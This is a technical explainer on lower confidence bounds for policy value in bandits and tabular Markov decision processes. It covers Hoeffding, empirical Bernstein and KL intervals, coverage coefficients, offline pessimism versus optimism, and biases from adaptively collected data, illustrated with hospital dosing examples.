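# Lower confidence bounds on policy value in bandits and tabular Markov decision processes

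## What is a lower confidence bound on a policy's value?

A lower confidence bound on a policy's value is a number, computed from data, that with high probability does not exceed the total reward the policy would earn on average. Statisticians compute it by estimating the value and subtracting a margin for the estimate's uncertainty. Adding the same margin gives an upper confidence bound, and many learning algorithms explore by trying whichever option has the highest upper bound. The lower bound is useful when a bad outcome must be avoided, such as when deciding whether to replace a policy that already works.

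Suppose a hospital doses patients by a fixed rule, and 70% of 10,000 patients have recovered. In a trial of a new rule on 20 comparable patients, 16 (80%) recovered. The hospital must decide whether to switch. The margins below come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expectation. They are wide enough that all four bounds hold together with probability at least 95%.

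| Rule | Patients | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.685 | 0.715 |
| New | 20 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1 (the maximum) |

The greedy choice is the option with the highest estimate, which here is the new rule. The optimistic choice is the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is also the new rule. The pessimistic choice is the option with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB). This is the current rule, because data from 20 patients can't rule out a recovery rate as low as 47% under the new rule. If the 80% rate held in a larger trial with a size fixed beforehand, about 170 patients would be enough to raise the new rule's lower bound above the current rule's.

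Testing a new rule, such as the hospital's, by putting it into use can be a poor idea. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, lists several such situations. A dosing program that explores in intensive care could harm patients, nobody can reverse a bad decision in a financial market, and sometimes the environment that produced the records no longer exists. The hospital's lopsided patient counts are also typical. Historical data usually come from the policy already in deployment, as He (2023) observes in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so the records tend to contain much more information about current practice than about any alternative.

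### Bandits and tabular Markov decision processes

The hospital's choice is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and finitely many actions, called arms. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms, because the ordinary one-armed machine takes its players' money over time, as a bandit would. They thought sequential clinical trials a worthier setting. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study a version in which each arm a has an unknown reward distribution with mean r(a), and successive pulls give independent draws from it. A policy that always pulls arm a then has value r(a) per pull.

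Dosing in intensive care, however, usually involves a series of decisions. A dose changes the patient's blood pressure, which affects the choice of the next dose. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such problems. At each step, the decision maker observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s,a), and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The MDP is tabular when it has finitely many states and actions and the learner estimates each state-action pair separately, without assuming that similar pairs behave alike.

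A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, and the literature has two conventions for keeping that total finite, both of which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out. With a horizon H, the process stops after H steps and the value is a plain sum:

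V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | first state s ].

In this convention the transition probabilities and the policy may change from step to step. With a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, the process runs forever and later rewards count for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s ].

The value therefore lies between 0 and H in the first case and between 0 and 1/(1−γ) in the second. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it replaces H as the upper limit. With γ = 0.99, it is 100. Averaging V^π(s) over the distribution of starting states gives a single number for the policy, written V^π. A bandit is the special case with one state and γ = 0.

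A companion quantity, Q^π(s,a), is the expected total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. In the discounted case

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s'. At least one policy, π*, attains the highest value from every starting state at once. The sub-optimality of a chosen policy is the value of π* minus the value of the policy chosen.

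### Logged data and the empirical model

Logged data are a fixed set of previously collected records (s, a, r, s') that the learner cannot add to. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, assume for simplicity that the state-action pairs in the log are independent draws from an unknown distribution μ(s,a). Real logs usually consist of whole trajectories, where each record depends on the one before, so their state-action pairs are not independent.

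The learner counts N(s,a), the number of records in the log in which action a occurred in state s. The average reward over those records estimates r(s,a), and the fraction of them that led to s' estimates P(s'|s,a). These estimates make up the empirical model. A pair with no records has nothing to average, so it needs a convention. Chi and colleagues give every next state the same estimated probability. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the estimated reward to 0 and the margin to 1, the full range of a reward.

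The empirical model lets an analyst estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. Suppose the dosing problem has 10 blood-pressure states and 3 doses. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign one dose to each state, and the log will contain few or no complete courses of treatment under most of these policies. But the model has only 30 state-action pairs, and once the analyst has estimates for those, they can be used to estimate the value of any of the 59,049 policies.

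How much an error at one pair matters depends on how often the policy goes there. The discounted visit frequency of a pair is

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(policy π is at (s,a) at step t),

with t running from 0 upwards. These frequencies add up to 1 over all pairs, and the policy's value is the average of r(s,a) under them, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). If a policy spends 2% of its discounted time at some pair, an error of 0.5 in that pair's mean reward shifts the estimated value by 0.01/(1−γ). With a finite horizon one keeps a separate set of frequencies for each step.

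### What the probability is a probability of

A lower confidence bound is a function L of the dataset D such that

Pr( L(D) ≤ V^π ) ≥ 1−δ.

An upper confidence bound U(D) satisfies the same condition with U(D) ≥ V^π. In the constructions below, L is the estimate minus a width b, and U is the estimate plus b. The width is called a bonus when an algorithm adds it and a penalty when an algorithm subtracts it. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable probability that at least one of the stated bounds is wrong.

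In this definition the data are random and V^π is fixed but unknown. If somebody collected the data again, L would change and V^π would not. Imagine 1,000 hospitals with identical patients, each repeating the comparison in the table with its own fresh records. Each would compute its own four bounds, and on average no more than 50 of the 1,000 would have a wrong one. For the one hospital with the figure 0.47, the new rule's true recovery rate is either above 0.47 or it isn't. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability, after seeing these 20 patients, that the true rate exceeds 0.47. Calculating that probability would require a prior distribution over recovery rates, which this definition does not include. Lai and Robbins already defined their upper bounds this way, with the probability taken over the observations for a fixed, unknown parameter.

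If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then 0 is a correct lower bound on every policy's value, for every dataset, with probability 1, but it is useless because it ranks all policies equal. Most of the theory is therefore about making the width as small as the data allow while keeping the bound correct with at least the stated probability.

δ covers all the bounds together because the hospital looks at every bound before picking an option, so a guarantee about one option named in advance would not be enough. Jamieson uses the term "good event" for the case in which all the required inequalities hold simultaneously, across every state, action and step. This event has probability at least 1−δ. Once we assume it, the rest of a proof typically involves only inequalities between fixed numbers, with no probability.

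Chi and colleagues bound the chosen policy's sub-optimality with high probability, while Rashidinejad and colleagues mostly bound its average over possible datasets. The high-probability bound is more informative for someone who must avoid a bad outcome, because a learner that loses everything in 1% of datasets and nothing in the rest still has a small average loss.

### The coverage coefficient

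Lower bounds can only be tight where there are records, so any guarantee must depend on what the log covers. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient C*, the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of the ratio

d^π*(s,a) / μ(s,a),

which compares how often the optimal policy visits a pair with how often the data contain it. In a bandit the optimal policy always pulls the best arm, so its visit frequency there is 1 and C* is one divided by that arm's share of the log. An optimal arm that makes up 25% of the log has C* = 4. Out of 1,000 records, about 1,000/4 = 250 then concern the arm that matters. Xuezhou Zhang, in *Offline RL*, a set of university lecture slides, arrives at the same reciprocal.

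The smallest possible value, C* = 1, means that the log visits pairs exactly as often as the optimal policy does, as if an expert had produced it. If the optimal policy visits a pair that the log never contains, C* is infinite. C* does not depend on how the remaining records are spread. If 25% of the log is on the best arm, C* is 4 whether the other 75% is on one bad arm or spread over fifty. Older analyses often took the largest ratio over all policies instead of the optimal one alone. That is far more demanding, because a single useless arm with a 0.1% share of the log raises the all-policy coefficient to 1,000.

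The learner normally doesn't know C*, because computing it requires knowing which policy is best. In the hospital example, treat the shares in the log of 10,020 patients as the sampling probabilities. C* is then about 1.002 if the current rule is better and 10,020/20 = 501 if the new rule is better, though the records are the same in both cases. C* therefore appears in theorems about how well a method performs, not among the method's inputs. We can also define the coefficient for any other policy, which lets us describe how well a method competes with a policy that is well covered and good but not necessarily the best.

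### From optimism to pessimism

Bandit researchers first used confidence bounds for exploration. Lai and Robbins wanted to sample mostly from the arm with the best average so far, while giving the other arms enough trials to be dismissed. Their rule considers each arm in turn and gives it another trial if its upper bound is at least as high as the current leader's estimated mean. Otherwise, the leader gets the trial. In *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ren and Zhang (2024) credit the later rule of picking the arm with the highest upper bound to Lai's 1987 paper, *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. Lai derived the bounds from boundary-crossing theory and showed that the resulting rules were asymptotically optimal. Ren and Zhang add that the later machine-learning literature was slow to cite this paper. Auer and colleagues then proved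 guarantees for a simple version, UCB1, that hold after any number of plays and not only in the limit. Other researchers extended this optimistic approach to MDPs by adding a bonus to the estimate of Q for each state-action pair.

Pessimism for logged data came much later. In 2020 several groups were already building algorithms on the intuition that a learner should avoid states and actions its data barely cover. Chi and colleagues credit the theory behind the principle to Jin, Yang and Wang, who proposed pessimistic value iteration, and to Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose paper followed soon after, in March 2021. Both methods subtract a penalty where the exploring algorithms add a bonus.

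The sources give quite different impressions of how close this makes online optimism and offline pessimism. Zhang's slides, from a course that its web page, *DS 543 Introduction to Reinforcement Learning (Spring 2024)*, describes as "math-lite", present the symmetry between the two as one of the most important observations in reinforcement learning. According to the slides, any exploration method based on a reward bonus converts immediately into a robust method for logged data, and the programmer only has to "change the “+” sign to “-”". The survey by He describes the step from exploration to pessimistic value iteration in much the same way, as changing addition to subtraction.

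Rashidinejad and colleagues warn against the same picture. They write that the lower-bound method at first glance mirrors the upper-bound method with the sign of the bonus flipped, but that the offline story is "much more subtle". In bandits, choosing by the upper bound achieves optimal regret (the reward lost by not always playing the best arm), while choosing by the lower bound is provably not optimal across all values of C* when the learner doesn't know which value applies. Chi and colleagues take a similar tone, writing that pessimism is reminiscent of optimism but "works for drastically different reasons". The slides cover what to change in the code, whereas Rashidinejad and colleagues ask how the resulting choice compares with the best that any method could do.

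## How does one bonus give both an upper and a lower bound in a bandit?

Subtracting the bonus from an arm's average reward instead of adding it gives a correct lower bound in a bandit, at least for the most common bonus. That bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the same limit on how far an average can land above or below its expectation.

### Deriving the bonus

Suppose an arm has mean reward r, and n pulls of it gave independent rewards r₁, …, r_n between 0 and 1, with n fixed before any reward was seen. The next section covers data gathered adaptively, which need more care. Let r̂ be the average of the n rewards. We want to bound the probability that r̂ exceeds r by ε or more.

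The proof, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out in full, begins by picking a number λ > 0 and exponentiating. The event r̂ − r ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(λ Σ(r_i − r)) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the chance that a nonnegative random quantity reaches some level is at most its expectation divided by that level, so

Pr( r̂ − r ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[ exp(λ Σ(r_i − r)) ].

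Because the rewards are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors, one per pull. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by e^(λ²/8). The 8 appears because a variable confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4, and the second-order term of a Taylor expansion halves it. The right-hand side is now at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε. Hence

Pr( r̂ − r ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

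Applying the same argument to the negatives of the rewards gives the same bound on Pr( r − r̂ ≥ ε ). Both bounds require the rewards to be independent. If somebody flipped a fair coin once and copied the result n times, the average would be 0 or 1, which differs from the mean by 1/2 however large n is.

With A arms, there are 2A ways to go wrong, since each arm's average can be too high or too low. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of them happens to the sum of their separate probabilities, and it holds however the events depend on one another. If we allow each event a probability of δ/(2A), the total is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ/(2A) and solving for ε gives the width

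b = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1−δ, every arm's mean then lies between that arm's r̂ − b and r̂ + b, where b is calculated from the arm's own n. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract this b as the penalty in their bandit algorithm. Setting A = 2 in b gives the margins in the hospital table.

The bonus b depends far more on the number of pulls than on A or δ. Halving b takes four times as many pulls. But A and δ appear inside a logarithm, so with δ = 0.05, going from 3 arms to 3,000 makes b only 56% larger, and with 3 arms, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes it 22% larger. If rewards lie between 0 and M instead of 0 and 1, b is M times as large.

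### Which errors matter for the lower bound

The lower bound r̂ − b is wrong when r̂ exceeds r by more than b, which happens when an arm's sampled rewards were unusually high. Subtracting b as a penalty therefore protects against overestimates. Adding b as a bonus protects against underestimates, because the upper bound r̂ + b is wrong only when unusually low rewards put r̂ more than b below r.

An analyst who needs only lower bounds can ignore the A events in which an average is too low. The width then shrinks to √( ln(A/δ) / (2n) ). *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives this form for a finite set of candidates. With three arms and δ = 0.05, the width is 7.5% narrower, which is equivalent to having 17% more data. With 3,000 arms, it is only 3% narrower.

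The narrower width is enough for a guarantee about the chosen arm's own mean. To compare that arm with the best one, we also need the best arm's average not to fall too far below its mean. This adds one event, because there is only one best arm (if several tie, we can fix one in advance). The logarithm becomes ln((A+1)/δ), between the one-sided and two-sided versions.

Papers also put the factor of 2 in different places. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) keeps ln(K/δ) for K arms and accounts for both the upper and lower bounds in the failure probability, which is 2δ per round. Checking what δ covers in each paper helps when comparing published widths.

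### Three arms and three different choices

Suppose there are three arms, X, Y and Z, and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2A/δ) = ln 120 ≈ 4.79.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Width b | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.551 | 0.649 |
| Y | 50 | 0.68 | 0.219 | 0.461 | 0.899 |
| Z | 4 | 0.50 | 0.774 | −0.274 | 1.274 |

Optimism picks Z, the greedy rule picks Y, and pessimism picks X. Z has the lowest average of the three, and optimism picks it only because its mean is still so uncertain after four pulls. Pessimism picks X because its mean is at least 0.551 on the good event, a higher lower bound than the data support for Y or Z. All three intervals overlap, so the data don't establish which arm is best.

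The three rules differ only in the value of one parameter, α. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, score each arm by r̂ + α/√n and choose the arm with the highest score. A positive α rewards uncertainty, a negative α penalises it, and α = 0 gives the greedy choice. In our example, the full Hoeffding bonus corresponds to α = 1.55 and the full penalty to α = −1.55. (Xiao and colleagues use a larger constant because they allow noisier rewards that may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.) Z has the highest score when α is above 0.50, Y when α is between −0.73 and 0.50, and X when α is below −0.73. The choice switches from Y to X once the penalty reaches about 47% of its full size, so a slightly wider or narrower valid width would still have led to X.

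### Replacing rewards by costs

Maurer and Pontil dispose of the second tail of Hoeffding's inequality in a single sentence, by replacing each Z with 1−Z. The same substitution shows how the two bounds are related. Replace every reward r_i by the cost c_i = 1 − r_i. Costs also lie between 0 and 1, their average is ĉ = 1 − r̂, and b is unchanged because it depends only on n, A and δ. Therefore

r̂ − b = 1 − (ĉ + b).

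If each reward r is replaced with 1 − r, the lower bound in the original problem equals one minus the upper bound in the new one, for every dataset. The lower bound is wrong exactly when the upper bound is, so the two have the same failure probability. A proof that one kind of bound is correct for all reward distributions on [0,1] therefore also proves that the other is.

In the example, X has an average cost of 0.40 and an upper bound of 0.449 on its mean cost, so the lower bound on its mean reward is 1 − 0.449 = 0.551. With costs, a pessimist picks the arm with the lowest upper bound, which is still X because the upper bounds for Y and Z are 0.539 and 1.274. An optimist picks the arm with the lowest lower bound, which is still Z. Replacing rewards with costs swaps the two bounds and swaps "highest" with "lowest", so each rule chooses the same arm as before. It doesn't turn optimism into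 pessimism, and it gives no reason to think that the two rules perform equally well.

This can make the literature confusing. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses losses, so its "Upper Confidence Bound" algorithm selects the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound. The book keeps the traditional name to avoid confusion with other work. According to Seldin, researchers who study independent random rewards usually work with rewards, while those who study adversarially chosen outcomes usually work with losses. For independent draws, the choice makes no difference.

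Some problems have both rewards and costs. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) build an exploration policy that seeks a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on a safety cost. Both bounds are optimistic, because the bonus is added to the reward estimate and subtracted from the cost estimate. The bounds' widths measure the disagreement between several learned estimates and don't come from a concentration inequality, so the construction does not by itself set a failure probability.

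### Using the variance

Hoeffding's width is the same for an arm that pays 0.5 every time as for one that pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip. Maurer and Pontil improve on this with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance

V = Σ (r_i − r_j)² / (n(n−1)), summed over pairs i < j.

Their theorem covers one side of one arm, and its proof combines two events, one for the average and one for the estimated variance. Applying the theorem to both sides of A arms gives the width

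b = √( 2V ln(4A/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(4A/δ) / (3(n−1)).

The first term is small when the rewards vary little. The second accounts for the error in estimating the variance, and it falls like 1/n. Since V depends only on differences between rewards, replacing r by 1−r leaves it unchanged. The interval is therefore symmetric, and the same b again serves as both bonus and penalty.

The second term makes the bound wider than Hoeffding's for small samples, even if every reward was identical. With three arms and δ = 0.05, that term alone exceeds the Hoeffding width whenever n is 70 or less. For Y, with its 50 pulls, it is 0.26, compared with a Hoeffding width of 0.22.

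### Using the KL divergence

Another way to narrow the interval is to avoid the approximation in Hoeffding's lemma. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, the expectation of e^(λr_i) is exactly 1 − r + re^λ. For other rewards in [0,1] with the same mean, it is at most that, because the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. If we keep this expression and minimise over λ as before, we get, for any x above r,

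Pr( r̂ ≥ x ) ≤ e^(−n·kl(x‖r)),

where

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. It is 0 when p = q and grows as q moves away from p in either direction.

The confidence interval consists of every q for which kl(r̂‖q) ≤ ln(2A/δ)/n. Its smallest member is the lower bound and its largest is the upper bound. The endpoints generally have no simple formula, but bisection finds them quickly. The KL interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, because kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p−q)² (Pinsker's inequality) and replacing the divergence with 2(p−q)² gives Hoeffding's interval.

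Researchers have used the upper end of this interval for exploration. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, prove that the resulting algorithm has a better regret bound than UCB for any reward distribution on a bounded range. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes ordinary UCB as the same algorithm with a quadratic divergence.

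To compare the three methods, suppose that one of three arms has 1,000 pulls and an average reward of 0.95, again with δ = 0.05. The table shows the interval for two sets of rewards with that average.

| Rewards | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ones and 50 zeros | 0.901 to 0.999 | 0.914 to 0.986 | 0.926 to 0.969 |
| 500 rewards of 0.90 and 500 of 1.00 | 0.901 to 0.999 | 0.932 to 0.968 | 0.926 to 0.969 |

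With rewards of 0 or 1, the KL method has the best lower bound. When the rewards are closer together, the empirical Bernstein bound is better. The KL interval is the same in both rows because the method uses only the average reward and treats every arm as though its rewards were always 0 or 1, which gives the highest variance possible for rewards in [0,1] with a given mean. An analyst can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one, but must then divide δ between them, because either could fail.

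The KL method's advantage over Hoeffding grows as the average approaches 1. If all 1,000 rewards equal 1, the KL lower bound is (δ/(2A))^(1/n) ≈ 0.995, whereas Hoeffding's is 0.951. In this case the penalty falls roughly like 1/n, so doubling the data nearly halves it. The advantage is much smaller near the middle of the range. For Y, the KL lower bound is 0.463 and Hoeffding's is 0.461.

### Lopsided intervals

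The KL intervals in the table extend 0.024 below the average but only 0.019 above it. An arm that pays 0 or 1 with mean 0.93 has more variable rewards than one with mean 0.97. An average of 0.95 could therefore more easily have come from a mean below it than from one equally far above it.

So a single b no longer works for both bounds, and subtracting the upper bound's bonus gives the wrong lower bound. Suppose a programmer computes the KL upper bound's bonus of 0.0185 and subtracts it from the average of 0.95 to get a "lower bound" of 0.9315. This is higher than the correct value of 0.926. If the true mean were 0.9315, the KL inequality would only limit the probability of an average of 0.95 or more to about 5%, which is six times the 0.83% that δ/(2A) allows for each error.

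Reflection still works because swapping the two terms in the definition shows that kl(p‖q) = kl(1−p‖1−q). The interval for the costs is therefore the interval for the rewards with each endpoint subtracted from 1. An average cost of 0.05 gives an interval from 0.031 to 0.074, with the longer side now above the average. A programmer can get the lower bound on reward by running the upper-bound code on the average cost and subtracting the result from 1. This solves an exercise in Seldin's book on reusing the code for one end of the interval to compute the other.

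### Clipping to the known range

Z's Hoeffding interval runs from −0.274 to 1.274, although a mean reward must lie between 0 and 1. Clipping replaces a negative lower bound with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1. This doesn't reduce the probability that the interval contains the mean reward r. If r is at least r̂ − b, it is also at least the larger of r̂ − b and 0, because r is never negative. The same argument applies to the upper bound. Replacing each reward x with 1 − x still turns lower bounds into upper bounds after clipping, since a lower bound clipped at 0 becomes an upper bound clipped at 1. The KL interval always stays between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping. For Z it runs from 0.023 to 0.977.

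Clipping can produce ties. If two arms have each had four pulls, with averages of 0.50 and 0.75, both have a clipped upper bound of 1, though their unclipped bounds differ. An optimistic learner then needs a tie-breaking rule, or it can rank the arms by their unclipped bounds and use the clipped ones only to report bounds on the means.

A narrower known range helps much more than clipping at the ends of a wide one. If the analyst in the earlier example had known that every reward lies between 0.90 and 1.00, Hoeffding's width would have been a tenth as large, and the interval would have run from 0.945 to 0.955, which is tighter than every entry in the table. But the analyst has to know the range in advance, because observing 1,000 rewards with none below 0.90 doesn't rule out an occasional 0.

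An untried arm has no average, and Hoeffding's width grows without limit as n shrinks towards 0, so the arm's interval is the whole known range, [0,1]. Under optimism the arm gets the value 1 and no other arm can rank above it, while under pessimism it gets 0 and any arm with a positive lower bound ranks above it. Both values are correct bounds. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* includes a case in which the untried arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A learner that picks the arm with the highest lower bound and ranks the untried arm last will never discover this, and it loses a total reward of T over T rounds.

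Without clipping, the learner can rank an arm it has tried below one it hasn't. By convention, an untried arm has an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores −1. With three arms and δ = 0.05, an arm pulled once has a penalty of 1.55, so if its reward was 0.5, it scores −1.05. This affects the choice only when no arm scores above −1. Clipping prevents this ranking by giving both arms a lower bound of 0.

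## When does the bound hold with the stated probability?

Hoeffding's inequality holds with its stated probability only if the rewards stay within a known range, the pulls are independent, and the number of pulls is fixed in advance. If a decision is based on the bound, the logged rewards must also be representative of the arm's rewards after the decision. For a lower bound on one arm alone, with n = 1,000 pulls and δ = 0.05, the width is √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.039.

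### Conditions on the rewards and the log

Suppose an arm pays 1 on almost every pull but loses 20,000 with probability 1 in 10,000, so its mean is about −1. The loss has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 pulls. An analyst who sees 1,000 rewards of 1 and assumes a range of 0 to 1 reports a lower bound of 0.961. The empirical Bernstein bound is even further above the true mean, at 0.991, because the sample variance is 0.

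Rewards can have unlimited range if large deviations from the mean are rare enough. The usual condition is that rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian, which means E[e^(λ(x−r))] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where x is a reward and r its mean. Normally distributed rewards satisfy this with σ equal to their standard deviation, and Hoeffding's lemma shows that rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy it with σ = 1/2. The width is then σ√( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ).

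For a lower bound, a known floor under the rewards matters more than a known ceiling. If rewards are never negative but occasionally enormous, the analyst can replace every reward above some threshold c with c. This cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on the original mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this method and notes that the analyst must fix c independently of the data used for the bound and, if rewards can be negative, must know how low they can go.

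The proof does not require independent rewards. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) requires only that each reward's deviation from its expected value, called martingale noise, average zero given everything that came before. Shared causes break this condition. If 1,000 patients come from 50 wards of 20, and everyone in a ward has the same outcome, the log contains only 50 independent results. The correct width is then 0.173, more than four times the 0.039 that the analyst would calculate by treating all 1,000 records as independent.

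If the mean changes over time, the bound of Howard and colleagues applies to the average of the means so far. If an arm's recovery rate was 0.80 for the first 500 patients and 0.60 for the next 500, the log will average about 0.70 and give a lower bound of about 0.66. This is correct for the period as a whole but too high for the next patient. Old records cannot rule out a change after they end, but an analyst who assumes that the rate will fall by at most some amount can subtract that amount from the bound.

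A hidden cause of both the logged action and the reward is harder to spot. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mild cases and half are severe. Mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe cases 50%, and a new drug changes neither rate. Doctors prefer to try the drug on mild cases, who make up 80% of the patients taking it. The recovery rate on the drug is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and 1,000 records give a lower bound of about 0.78. But if every patient took the drug, only 70% would recover. With more data, the lower bound rises towards 0.82, even further above the true rate.

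If the log contains each patient's severity, the analyst can treat it as part of the state and estimate the two groups separately. If it doesn't, the analyst can't detect the error from the log alone. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, point out that interpreting such estimates causally requires conditions familiar from research on treatment effects, including exchangeability, which rules out hidden causes such as unrecorded severity. A trial that assigns treatments at random satisfies exchangeability by design. For records of ordinary practice, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that the standard methods of adjustment typically can't provide guarantees for finite samples, so the analyst has to rely on approximations that improve as the sample grows.

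The bound applies to the mean of whatever the log records. If the log records a proxy score F instead of the outcome of interest Y, a lower bound on the mean of F may not be a lower bound on the mean of Y. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the identity E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y−F]. A person audits a random sample of cases to find Y, and the analyst bounds the two terms separately and adds the results. This requires bounded observations and known audit probabilities, and the resulting bound can be loose. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, Y−F has a range of length 2, and correcting for an audit rate of 10% increases this to 20. The Hoeffding-type width for the correction is then 20 times as large as for a reward between 0 and 1 over the same number of cases.

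### Simultaneous coverage

If 20 independent arms each have a lower bound that fails exactly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Picking the arm with the highest lower bound makes it more likely that the chosen arm's bound is too high. Suppose all 20 arms have a mean of 0.5 and 1,000 pulls each, and each arm's lower bound is above its mean 5% of the time. The highest bound is above 0.5 whenever any of the 20 is, so the chosen arm's bound is wrong 64% of the time.

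Hoeffding's bounds usually fail less often than the stated probability allows. If the rewards are fair coin flips, each of the 20 bounds fails about 0.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure is about 14%, still almost three times the stated 5%. The analyst also can't count on a tighter method, such as the KL interval, to fail less often than stated.

The union bound fixes the problem by allowing each arm a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which widens the margin from 0.039 to 0.055. Knowing that the arms are independent would raise the allowed probability only to 0.00256. The count of 20 must include every arm the analyst considered, even those left out of the final comparison.

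### Counts that depend on the rewards

When a UCB algorithm gathers the data, it pulls an arm more often if the arm's early rewards were good, so the number of pulls is random and depends on the rewards that the analyst wants to average. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 1,000 applies to the average of an arm's first 1,000 rewards. It doesn't guarantee the same probability among only the runs in which the algorithm pulled the arm exactly 1,000 times, because the rewards helped determine which runs those were.

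Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example that can be worked out by hand. Two arms each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. A greedy learner pulls each arm once, then pulls the arm with the higher reward a third time, choosing arm 1 if they tie. There are three cases for arm 1:

- If its first reward is 1, it gets another pull, and its average is 0.75 in expectation.
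- If both arms start with 0, it also gets another pull, and its average is 0.25 in expectation.
- If it starts with 0 and arm 2 starts with 1, it gets no more pulls, and its average stays at 0.

These cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected average is 0.4375, below the true mean of 0.5. Further pulls after a lucky start bring the average back towards the mean, but the learner may never pull the arm again after an unlucky start, which leaves the low average in the log.

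Nie and colleagues prove that, at any fixed time, the expected value of each arm's average reward is no higher than the arm's true mean if the algorithm has two properties. Raising an arm's average must never make the algorithm less likely to pull that arm, and when the algorithm pulls a different arm, the first arm's rewards must not affect which one it pulls. Greedy choice, the UCB-type algorithm lil'UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks arms by drawing from a posterior distribution, have both properties. The bias is strictly negative whenever the number of pulls depends on the arm's own rewards.

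This applies to an arm chosen beforehand and a time fixed beforehand. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, warn that the earlier result could give analysts false comfort, because other kinds of adaptivity push averages upwards. They start from the fact that an arm's total reward has expectation r·E[N], where N is the number of pulls. The total is also r̂N, and rearranging gives

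E[r̂] − r = −Cov(r̂, N) / E[N].

An arm's average is biased downward if the arm gets more pulls when its average is high, as under UCB, and upward if it gets fewer, as when an experiment stops early because of good results. For example, if an analyst pulls a fair-coin arm until it first pays 1, its expected average is 0.69. Choosing the arm with the highest average also creates an upward bias, even if every arm had the same fixed number of pulls.

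All three effects occur in lil'UCB when it is used to find the best arm, because it samples adaptively, stops adaptively and then reports the arm it pulled most. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average reward is higher, in expectation, than its true mean. They confirmed this in simulations with three arms and 10,000 trials per setting. The bias was larger when the best arm was further ahead, because the algorithm stopped sooner and had fewer rewards to average.

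A lower bound can be too high with probability greater than δ even when the estimate behind it has a negative bias. The bias lowers the bound on average over all runs, but δ limits how often the bound is too high, and a small average error doesn't determine how often large errors occur. A negative bias more obviously threatens the upper bound, because an arm whose early rewards are low by chance tends to be sampled less, so its estimate tends to stay too low.

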